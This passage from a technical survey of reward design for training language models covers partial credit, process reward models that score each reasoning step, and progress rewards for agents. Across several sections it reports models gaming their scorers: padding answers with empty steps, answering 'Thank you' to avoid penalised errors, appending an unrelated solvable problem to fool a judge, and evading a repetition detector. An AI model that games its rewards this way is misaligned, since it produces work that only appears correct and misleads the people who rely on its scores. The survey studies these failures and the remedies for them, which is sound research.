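When trained on the fraction reward alone, the model got stuck on partial solutions. For example, a factory that rejects every robot could earn partial credit without solving the puzzle, because it passes every test where rejection is the right answer. But a short period of partial credit made full successes just common enough for the model to learn from the all-tests reward. After the switch to that reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly.

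Such a low success rate can be enough because each update used 768 attempts, 16 on each of 48 puzzles. Even if only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about half of the updates will include at least one success.

This recipe doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the fraction of tests passed rose slightly and leveled off, but the model never fully solved a puzzle. Training on other tasks first can be an alternative to partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the model on easier puzzles and then on puzzles about matching color patterns, after which it went on to master the original family. This didn't work when they replaced the pattern puzzles with equally difficult ones about treating colors as binary digits, so the practice tasks had to teach a relevant skill.

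Li and colleagues tried the same switch from one reward to the other and found no benefit, but their models could already solve many of the problems. The DeepSeek model also failed to solve 774 training problems after GRPO training with either reward, so partial credit didn't help it solve most of the hard ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the Manufactoria puzzles all had closely related solutions, so a single discovery could help with hundreds of them. Sun and colleagues point out that in a mixed collection, training returns to any particular hard problem too rarely for the model to build on a lucky success.

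### When a model does the checking

For many instructions, no program can check whether an answer complies. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each prompt into a checklist and judge each item separately, then rewards the fraction satisfied. Partial credit has a different benefit here, because it averages several unreliable judgments instead of relying on one. If the errors are independent, the variance of the average over K items is at most 1/(4K).

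The cost is that incomplete answers get rewarded. Dash and colleagues give a condition under which the checklist still produces a more accurate update than a single overall verdict. For an answer that fails at least one item, it is enough that

(f + dΔ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ F

where f is how often the judge wrongly approves an unsatisfied item, d is how much more often it approves a satisfied one, Δ is the fraction of items the answer really satisfies, and F is how often a single overall verdict wrongly approves such an answer.

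For example, if a checklist has five items and a judge approves 90% of satisfied items and 10% of unsatisfied ones, then f = 0.1 and d = 0.8. For an answer that satisfies one item, the left side is about 0.12, so the checklist is better whenever the overall verdict is wrong at least 12% of the time. For an answer that satisfies four items, that threshold rises to about 60%. Partial credit therefore distorts the update most for answers that are almost complete.

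Under this condition, the ideal update is the one from a perfectly accurate all-or-nothing reward, so helping learning get started doesn't count in partial credit's favor. Training with the checklist reward improved scores on IFEval, another test of following checkable instructions, by up to 11.1 points.

### How likely is full success at the start?

Whether partial credit helps depends mainly on how often the model fully succeeds before training, compared with how often it partly succeeds. If 10% of attempts are fully correct, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one correct answer 81% of the time. At 1% the figure is 15%, and at 0.1% it is 1.6%. Sampling more attempts helps. At a 1% success rate, a group of 96 would contain a correct answer 62% of the time.

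If the model never fully succeeds in as many attempts as the designer can run, partial credit may be the only way to get learning started, and the Manufactoria results suggest removing it once full successes begin to appear. If full success does appear but partial success is far more common, partial credit can leave the model stuck at partial success, and an all-or-nothing reward is often better if the designer can run enough attempts. If full and partial success are about equally common, the choice of reward matters much less.

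A designer can estimate both rates before training by sampling answers and scoring them. It is harder to find out whether the half-right answers resemble right ones, and the coding experiments show that the test score alone isn't enough to tell.

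## What happens when each reasoning step is rewarded?

A designer can score each step of a solution with a second model, called a process reward model, and add those scores to the reward. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 7, the step scores can show that the first six steps were fine, which partial credit for the finished answer can't. Process reward models are good at picking the best of several finished solutions, but using them as a reward in training has proved much harder.

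### Training a model to score steps

A process reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that gives a score after each step, often between 0 and 1. To train it, a designer needs many solutions with a label on every step. People can write the labels, but this is expensive. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used collection, took 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems.

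A program can also produce the labels. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. If any attempt reached the right answer, they labeled the latest step "correct". They then trained the process reward model to predict these labels.

This label shows whether the problem is still solvable, not whether the step helped. If the model finishing the solutions succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of its eight attempts will succeed 94% of the time, so a step that adds nothing will almost always be labeled "correct".

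In training, the scores enter the return as a sum:

return = α × (sum of the step scores) + reward for a correct answer − drift penalty

The drift penalty is standard in language-model training and discourages answers that the original model would have been very unlikely to give. Gao and colleagues set α to 1 and gave a reward of 5 for a correct answer.

### A return of 146

Gao and colleagues used this reward to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, with PPO and tested it on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The model solved 24.9% of the problems before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for correct answers only. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training data and did worse later in training.

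One sample shows that the model had learned to add steps that did no work. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula" as separate steps, without doing any of these things. The process reward model scored each of them above 0.95. The model then kept adding steps, some of them only a word or an emoji, until its return reached 146. "Step ready" earned 0.12 and "Step nothing" earned 0.13. At 0.12 each, 42 such steps add up to more reward than a correct answer.

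The step scores act as a level reward, like the one that rewarded the robot for standing next to the door. Each score is between 0 and 1, so an extra step never lowers the total and raises it unless the step scores 0. Suppose every step scores 0.9. A correct five-step solution then gets 4.5 for its steps and 5 for the correct answer, a total of 9.5, while a wrong solution with 11 steps gets 9.9.

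Some obvious corrections don't stop padding from raising the return. Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution with nonsense steps, with copies of a middle step, or with copies of the last sentence. All three kinds of padding could still raise the return when each step carried a penalty. Averaging the scores instead of adding them failed when the padding repeated the last sentence, because enough copies of a high-scoring sentence raise the average.

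### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. In the formulas for both, r_k is the process reward model's score for step k, and K is the number of steps.

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward for step k = min(r_k − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a step that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. An extra step can lower the total reward but never raise it.

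Delta pays the difference between adjacent scores:

- r_k − r_(k+1) for every step before the second-to-last
- r_(K−1) for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, where the reward for a correct answer takes over

The subtraction runs in the opposite direction from an ordinary difference reward, because each step earns its own score minus the next one. A good step followed by a bad one therefore gets a larger payment, which looks like a mistake. But training credits each step with everything earned from that step onward, and the later scores cancel by the same telescoping argument as in potential-based shaping. For a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, this gives:

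| Step | Score | Delta payment | Total from this step onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Each step except the last is credited with only its own score. The model still gains by choosing a high-scoring step over a low-scoring one, but it can't raise a step's credit by adding more steps after it.

These are the results on MATH for the 1.5B model. The first column uses the model's most probable choice at each token, and the second samples from its probabilities:

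| Reward | Most probable | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| With raw step scores (after one pass) | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| With Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| With Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta prevent the collapse, but the step scores then add little to accuracy. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both remedies together raised accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points over rewarding correct answers alone when answers were sampled. When the models always chose the most probable next token, the difference ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.9.

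### Judging a solution by its worst step

A proof with nine sound steps and one false one is still wrong. For this reason, people who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to training with a method called PURE. Each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and later steps get 0.

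In practice they use a softer version, which multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

adjusted score = r_k × exp(−r_k/T) / (sum of exp(−r_j/T) over all steps j)

Training then adds up the adjusted scores as usual. The smaller T is, the closer this comes to counting only the worst step.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nine-step solution from their training. The first three steps only think about the problem, and the other six try to solve it. Their process reward model can give negative scores, and T is 1 in this example:

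| Step | Score | Return with the sum | Return with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Ignoring the baseline, summing the scores makes the thinking steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely. A model trained this way learns to think about problems without solving them. So allowing negative scores doesn't by itself fix this problem. PURE makes every step less likely, especially step 5, where the first error occurs.

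In the experiments, Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems. Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five math benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With PURE, the same model did much better:

| Reward | Average on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 48.3% |
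| Step scores only | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus correct answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

The runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps to match the accuracy of the run without them. This speedup is more convincing than the five-point lead in the last row, because 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 questions. Cheng and colleagues also reported results for the best version of each model saved during training, which tends to make methods that later become unstable look better. Still, the combined reward also scored higher on the other two models, by about three to four points.

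### Three ways to fool the scorer

PURE delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained with step scores alone, the model eventually started earning more from the process reward model while giving fewer correct answers. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, this happened at step 270. They list three kinds of hacking:

- **Thinking without solving.** The sum causes this, as in the nine-step example.
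- **A single step.** An earlier version subtracted the average step reward of the other answers once per step. Of two answers with the same total, the one with more steps lost more, so the model learned to put everything into one enormous step.
- **No steps at all.** The model answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows. It gave these answers high scores, perhaps because they contain no mathematical errors.

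Counting only the worst step makes the last problem hard to avoid, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Cheng and colleagues dealt with it by adding the reward for correct answers on a tenth of the training problems.

That reward didn't make training safe either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues combined it with doubled step scores. Until step 360, none of the answers marked correct were highly repetitive. At step 361, some long, repetitive answers ended with the right result and so earned the full reward. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed. The researchers tried giving such answers no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed. The answer checker looks only at the final result, and the process reward model had not learned to penalize repetition.

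### From many small steps to one giant step

Rahman and colleagues used a process reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step, judges the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole solution. They found three exploits, even though such a model might seem harder to fool than one that outputs only a number.

When the final verdict was rewarded without restricting the format, the model tried the assigned problem and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The process reward model judged the appended problem and gave full marks. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. Requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it stopped this.

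The second exploit appeared when they gave 60% of the weight to the verdict and 40% to the fraction of steps judged correct. The model split simple arithmetic into more and more steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. Extra correct steps raise the fraction by making each mistake a smaller share of the total. With one wrong step, the fraction is 18/19 = 0.947 for the shorter solution and 38/39 = 0.974 for the longer one.

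A third reward scored each step as +1 or −1 and divided by the number of steps in the solution, which counteracts the tendency of reward to grow with length. The model then found the opposite exploit and put its whole solution into a single step. This happened because the method compares each step's reward with the average over all steps in all 16 attempts at a problem.

Suppose 15 attempts have ten correct steps each, and one attempt has a single correct step. Each of the 150 steps in the ten-step attempts gets a reward of 0.1, and the single step gets 1. The average reward per step is about 0.106 and the standard deviation about 0.073, so the single step gets an advantage of +12.2. Each of the other steps is slightly below average, and adding up all ten gives the first step of a ten-step attempt an advantage of −0.8. Training therefore pushes strongly toward the single-step format, even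 though every step was correct.

In Rahman and colleagues' best-known result, a math model trained with rewards from their process reward model scored 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with rewards based on the true answers. However, the first model's rewards depended only on the final verdict, so the result doesn't show that rewarding each step helps.

One experiment used a process reward model's judgments of each step to decide which steps the verdict on the whole solution should apply to. If the verdict was above average, only the steps judged correct got credit. Otherwise, only the steps judged incorrect got blame. This method scored 44.0% on three benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when the verdict applied to every step equally. It still needed a penalty on the number of steps, because without one the model wrote solutions so long that the process reward model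 missed most of the errors.

### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

The remedies so far change how training combines the scores. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, change what the score measures. They use a second policy, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from just before a step and from just after it:

progress = prover's success rate after the step − its success rate before the step

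Suppose the prover succeeds 40% of the time from the current point. A useful step that raises this to 60% gets a reward of 0.2, and a mistake that lowers it to 10% gets −0.3. Restating the problem leaves the rate at 40% and gets 0, so padding a solution this way doesn't increase its total reward.

Running the prover many times at every step would make training too slow, so Setlur and colleagues collect examples in advance and train a network, the process advantage verifier, to predict each step's progress. They add this prediction to the usual reward for reaching the right answer.

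They also tried rewarding the prover's success rate instead of the change in it. The model learned to open every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", because this step was rewarded with the prover's existing chance of success even though it added nothing. Training never recovered, even though correct answers would have earned more reward. In theory, with exact values for every possible step, the two rewards produce the same update, because the success rate before the step is only a baseline. With only a few samples, subtracting that baseline makes a large difference.

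### Why the prover has to be a different policy

A model can't usefully serve as its own prover. Policy-gradient training already credits each step with its advantage, which is how much the step changed the model's own chance of success, so adding the same quantity again doesn't change the direction of the update. And if the model almost never succeeds, its chance of success is close to zero before and after nearly every step, so the advantage is close to zero too.

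A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step. One way to build a stronger prover is to let the model try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose a good step raises p from 0.05 to 0.15:

| Attempts K | Before the step | After the step | Progress |
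|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

A prover of moderate strength gives the strongest signal. In the search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, K = 4 worked best, ahead of both 2 and 32.

Setlur and colleagues support this with a theorem. For a small learning rate, one update improves the model by at least an amount proportional to

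variance of the prover's progress + average of (prover's progress × model's own advantage)

where both terms cover the steps the model might take next. The prover should therefore distinguish sharply between those steps without ranking them in the opposite order from the model's own chances of success. Nothing in this requires the prover to be better than the model. The theorem assumes exact values and a separate adjustable probability for every step, so it is a guide to choosing a prover and not a guarantee for real language models.

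The method also depends on crediting each step only with its own progress. If training also credited a step with the progress of all later steps, the prover's success rates would cancel as potentials do in potential-based shaping, and on average the prover would have no effect. Crediting only the step's own progress lets the prover influence learning, but it removes the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

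### Gains in search and training

Setlur and colleagues first used progress to guide a search in which the model proposes several next steps and continues from the most promising partial solutions. This search was more than 8% more accurate than writing many complete solutions and choosing the one scored highest by a model trained to judge final answers. In the paper's summary, they report that the search was 1.5 to 5 times more efficient in its use of computation, but in the detailed results they report 5 to 10 times.

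Adding progress rewards to reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters by about 7 points over outcome rewards alone, and the models learned about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both, although each model soon became better than its prover during training.

The trained models also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. With outcome rewards alone, a wrong final answer counts against every step in the attempt, including the good ones. A progress reward can reinforce a good step in a failed attempt, so the model learns to produce that step again and may complete the solution in a later attempt.

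### Do step rewards beat outcome rewards at scale?

There is little evidence from the largest training runs. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training with outcome rewards, and Cheng and colleagues note that it lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's reasoning models use process reward models, but this is an inference from OpenAI's published research, since the company hasn't disclosed how it trained those models.

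Smaller experiments show that accurate step rewards can help a lot. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem, which it initially solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised its success rate to 10%. When another language model also gave credit for five key parts of the solution, with larger rewards for later parts, the success rate reached 92%.

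However, Clay and colleagues had to know the solution to write that reward, and they tested the model on the problem it had trained on. They also trained a version that had first learned to avoid the correct answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem.

Learned scorers are much less reliable. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model using only the scores from existing process reward models. The scores rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy is unsurprising because the problems were very hard for such a small model, but the scores should have been low too. Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the increase in scores to style.

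One kind of process reward model they tested rated a solution by its last step, which led to elaborate but flawed reasoning. The other rated a solution by its worst step, which led to very short answers that avoided mistakes by saying almost nothing, much like the "Thank you" answers in PURE.

Better scorers may reduce reward hacking. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer without step labels or correct answers, using a language model's own probabilities that each step was right or wrong. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter math model with this scorer improved its accuracy by 4% compared with rewarding correct answers. Reward hacking still occurred, but it was rarer and milder than with a process reward model trained on human labels.

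*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method that rewards a step only if it raises the likelihood of the answer above its previous highest value, so the model can't be rewarded twice for the same gain. The full method beat outcome-only GRPO on all eight benchmarks. But it also trained the model to imitate its own correct solutions, and each comparison used a single run, so the step reward may not account for all of the improvement.

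The same failures appear outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned a process reward for writing critiques learned to repeat the same critique. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that kept gathering evidence but often stopped before producing a result. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

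Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed this. The agent then scored 0.568 on three types of task, only slightly more than the 0.559 scored by an agent trained on outcomes alone.

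## Do progress rewards help language-model agents finish long tasks?

In each turn, a language-model agent runs a command or clicks a link, reads the result and decides what to do next, often repeating this dozens of times before it submits its work. Usually it is rewarded only at the end, when a program checks the final files or database and gives 1 or 0. On long tasks every attempt may get 0, and a progress reward can then provide a signal to learn from. There is much less evidence that progress rewards help agents finish. In experiments that isolate the reward's effect, the gains are mostly small, and rewarding progress on the wrong turns can make agents worse.

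### When every rollout fails

If an agent solves a task with probability p, all G rollouts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Under group normalization, every advantage in that group is then zero:

| Chance of success | All fail, G = 8 | All fail, G = 16 | All fail, G = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 29% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 79% |

Groups in which every rollout succeeds matter less because, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out, the agent already behaves successfully there.

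Groups in which every attempt fails are common on long tasks because each stage adds another chance to fail. An agent that gets through each of six stages 60% of the time finishes about 5% of its attempts. With twelve such stages, it finishes about 0.2%, and about 98% of groups of eight attempts contain no success.

A single success in a group of eight rollouts is of limited help, because the other seven all get the same negative advantage, whether they stopped one step short or deleted the input files.

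Designers can work around this without a progress reward, for example by discarding the uninformative groups or sampling more rollouts of hard tasks. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran 16 rollouts on each of 112 tasks that the agent had failed four times. 70 of these tasks produced both successes and failures.

### Tasks built backward from the answer

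To reward progress, a designer has to judge half-finished work. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, made this easier by starting from the answer. In one of their tasks, the agent receives six months of messy retail data and has to build a clean database and two reports. A program creates the task in four steps:

1. It generates a complete, correct set of customers, products and transactions, called the latent world.
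2. It lists the stages of the work and which stages depend on which.
3. It writes the correct data to ordinary files and checks that it can recover the latent world from them exactly.
4. It damages the files in ways that it records, such as duplicating records or changing the format of a table.

The agent gets only the damaged files and the instructions, while the program already has the correct result of every stage and doesn't need to solve the task. Coding agents helped write these programs, but no language model is used to generate or grade the tasks. Hu and colleagues made 1,170 tasks this way in seven areas, including software engineering, digital forensics and quantum computing. Without further training, Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, solved 3.2% of them with one attempt at each.

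### Scoring a half-finished database

The progress measure Φ is a weighted sum of several checkpoint grades and runs from 0 to 1. After every turn, a scorer compares the agent's files with the latent world and grades each checkpoint from 0 to 1. If anything a checkpoint depends on has a lower grade, the checkpoint's grade drops to the lowest of those grades before Φ is calculated.

Here is an example with invented weights, in which each checkpoint depends on those above it:

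| Checkpoint | Weight | Own grade | Credited grade | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table layout | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Transactions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Links between tables | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Monthly totals | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

Φ is 0.55 here, and would be 0.78 without the dependency rule. If the transactions were entirely wrong, correct monthly totals would earn no credit.

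The reward for a rollout is

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ(final state)

To pass, the agent must submit work that a strict checker accepts. On each turn, it receives a reward of 0.25 times the change in Φ. These rewards are not discounted, so the intermediate values of Φ cancel in the total and only the final value is left.

In one group of eight rollouts on a retail task, the agent twice submitted an incomplete database and five times ran out of context, the limited amount of text it can handle in one attempt. In the remaining rollout, it built the whole database but never submitted it. The terminal reward was 0 for all eight, but the agent's progress differed, so training could still rank the rollouts.

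Hu and colleagues measured 24 such groups, half from the untrained 27B model and half from the trained one. The progress reward varied within every group, as designed, while all 192 rollouts had a terminal reward of 0. But even the trained model passed none of its 96 attempts at these retail tasks.

(If the training method divides by the spread of rewards, the weight of 0.25 cancels out in a group with no passes. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that agents can collapse for this reason when the extra reward doesn't track the task.)

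### Can an agent earn more by not finishing?

A passing rollout always earns more than a failing one on any single attempt. Passing means Φ = 1 and a reward of 1.25, while a failing rollout earns at most 0.25. A policy that always passes is therefore still the best possible.

Even so, Hu and colleagues say their scheme deliberately changes the objective. Potential-based shaping would subtract all the progress reward at the end, so every failed rollout would have the same total and the group would again provide no signal. They therefore keep the final progress term and give up potential-based shaping's guarantee.

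The change matters for policies that pass only some of the time. A policy that never passes but always gets 90% of the way would earn an average reward of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. One that passes 15% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing would average 0.15 × 1.25 ≈ 0.19, less than the policy that never passes.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues calculate when this can happen. If the worse policy passes with probability p₁ and the better one with probability p₂, the preference can reverse only when

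p₂ − p₁ < 0.2 × (1 − p₁)

The gap between the two policies' pass rates must therefore be under 20 percentage points. When the gap is close to that limit, the worse policy earns more reward only if its failed attempts nearly finish the task and the better policy's failed attempts make almost no progress. A small gap is easier to reverse. If one policy passes 4% of the time and another 5%, the first earns more if its failed attempts get about 5 percentage points further on average.

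Twenty points is a lot for a model that initially passes 3% of its training tasks. Hu and colleagues argue that any distortion would show up in their results because they test the trained models with strict pass rates.

### Safeguards against fake progress

The progress measure has to satisfy three conditions before Hu and colleagues use a task:

- **Anchored.** The untouched starting files score 0, and a workspace scores 1 exactly when the strict checker would accept it.
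- **Monotone.** The score rises as the agent completes checkpoints and falls when it destroys finished work.
- **Independent.** The progress scorer, the strict checker and the reference solutions share no code, so a bug in one doesn't carry over to the others.

They also test each task with 14 ways of cheating. These include submitting nothing, submitting a correctly formatted file with almost no content, copying the input, hard-coding the answer to one version of the task, and looking for the hidden answers. Each must score 0 on both the progress measure and the strict checker.

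These tests rule out only the exploits that the designers thought of. An agent in training may try others, so passing all 14 is useful evidence but doesn't show that the measure can't be exploited.

### What did the progress reward add?

To isolate the effect of the reward, Hu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 264 of the easier tasks. They tested it on 18 computing and math tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with five attempts at each. The mean score includes credit for partly solved tasks:

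| Training reward | Mean score | Attempts solved | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 6% | 1 of 18 | – |
| Terminal only | 0.25 | 6% | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
| Terminal plus level reward | 0.29 | 6% | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Terminal plus change in progress, one baseline for all turns | 0.28 | 6% | 1 of 18 | 10.9 |
| Full version: terminal plus change in progress, separate baseline for each turn | 0.29 | 7% | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

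The full version beat the terminal-only version by 0.04 on the mean score. It solved one more task and succeeded on 7% of attempts rather than 6%, a difference of about one success in 90. The training recipe lists a single random seed, so a difference this small might easily disappear in another run. Most of the measurable gain is also in partial credit, which is what the progress reward is given for.

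The difference in computing time is larger. Every version discarded groups with identical rewards and sampled new ones until it had eight groups with differing rewards. The version with only a terminal reward presumably discarded many more rollouts, which would explain why each of its steps took almost twice as much computing time.

Agents trained with the level reward matched those trained with the full version on mean score but solved no additional tasks. Hu and colleagues report that the level reward led to longer rollouts and that more agents ran out of context before submitting. This resembles the robot that collects a level reward for standing next to the door, but the cause may differ. The level version used a discount factor of 0, so training credited each turn only with its own reward. The agent had no incentive to prolong a rollout to collect later rewards, but the turns that prepared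 a successful submission got no credit for it either. The full version used a discount factor of 1, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the level reward from that of the discount factor.

*T1* (2026) describes a similar risk for agents working in a computer terminal. Rewarding the number of tests passed can encourage them to keep working just to pass more tests, although the number of turns didn't grow out of control in a run with a 122-billion-parameter model.

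Larger models also improved with the full recipe. On the same 18 tasks, the 27B model's success rate rose from 12% to 16% of attempts, and the number of tasks it solved at least once rose from three to five. On 18 tasks from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, a 320B model's success rate rose from 29% to 37% of attempts. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts stayed at 56%, so it mainly became more reliable at tasks it could already solve. The reward comparison in the table covers only the 9B model, so we can't tell how much of these improvements came from rewarding progress.

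### Crediting only the turns that made progress

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found that rewarding only the turns on which progress happened can be worse than crediting every turn equally.

The agents handled customer requests for an online shop. To exchange an item, an agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product, and then record the exchange. Only the last action changes the database, so in 98% of rollouts all the measured progress occurred on one turn, although success required five to eight tool calls.

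For each random seed, Zhou and colleagues collected one batch of rollouts from Qwen3-14B and used it to make a single training update with each reward. They then tested the models on new tasks, using a graded score:

| Reward and how training credited it | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure, credited to every turn | 0.484 |
| Final progress, credited to every turn | 0.563 |
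| Final progress, credited only to turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Final progress, credited to random turns | 0.513 |

Partial credit for the final result helped, but concentrating that credit on the turns that made progress removed the benefit. Choosing turns at random worked about as well as choosing the ones that made progress. Look-ups earned no credit because they left the database unchanged, even though the agent can't exchange an order without looking it up first.

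Zhou and colleagues then kept the total credit fixed and varied how many turns shared it, using a different model and benchmark. Putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 points compared with spreading it over every turn. Crediting the steps the checker could detect, about three per rollout, reduced the gap to 1.7 points, and crediting every tool call eliminated it.

Another solution is to credit each turn with all the progress that follows it, so that a look-up gets credit for the exchange it makes possible. This did about as well as crediting every turn. Hu and colleagues' full version also credits turns this way, which may be one reason it avoids the problem.

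The progress reward didn't need to be precise. A version with only three values (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the progress reward's advantage over the success-or-failure reward. These results come from single updates, so they don't show how the rewards would affect a full training run.

### Milestones on websites and phones

A designer who can't build tasks backward can ask a language model to write the milestones. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that use websites in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Gemini 2.5 Pro divided each task into subgoals, and a second model learned to predict how far along the agent was. The agent received a reward for the change in predicted progress as well as for success.

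With this method, Gemma3-12B's success rate rose from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a benchmark of web tasks. The best earlier open model had reached 38.4%. The 36.6-point gain is the effect of the whole training method, so it doesn't measure what the milestones alone contributed.

The subgoals were useful but imperfect. Agents that completed every subgoal still failed the task 21% of the time. In 40% of successful attempts, the agent skipped at least one subgoal, which usually meant it had found another valid route. Rewarding agents for completing each subgoal could discourage such routes.

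*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) suggests that progress rewards matter most when an attempt fails. Removing the basic progress reward from failed attempts hurt performance more than any other change tested. Adding it to successful attempts, which already earned rewards at critical steps, made performance worse.

Other results are mixed. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared reward frequencies in simple text-based games. Under the PPO algorithm, the success rate was 0.41 with a reward only for finishing. It was 0.29 with a reward about every three steps, no better than before training, but 0.58 with a reward on almost every step. Under another algorithm, RLOO, the success rate was 0.55 with either of the more frequent rewards and 0.35 with a reward only for finishing. In *InfoAgent* (2025), giving more weight to a process reward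 for search agents didn't improve their final performance, possibly because the training tasks were easy enough to learn from correct answers alone.

### When rewarding only success is enough

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards for agents that plan trips. Each agent searches for information such as flights and hotels, then writes an itinerary that must satisfy every rule, such as a budget limit. Before reinforcement learning, each model learned from 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model.

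The partial-credit reward counted the rules that the itinerary satisfied, and the staged reward switched from partial credit to success only during training. These are the success rates on 1,000 test requests:

| Reward | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% |
| Partial credit | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% |
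| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% |

The success-only reward worked almost as well as the best alternative at every model size. At a success rate of 6.9%, about 56% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success if all requests were equally hard. The remaining groups were enough for the smallest model to reach a success rate of 33.8%. Groups with no success waste computing time, but they prevent learning only when they make up almost all groups, and examples from a stronger model can raise the starting success rate enough to avoid that.

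Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from staged rewards and larger ones from partial credit throughout, although the differences are only a few points. *Planner-R1* (2025) found that smaller models depended more on partial credit, but found no measurable benefit from switching rewards during training.

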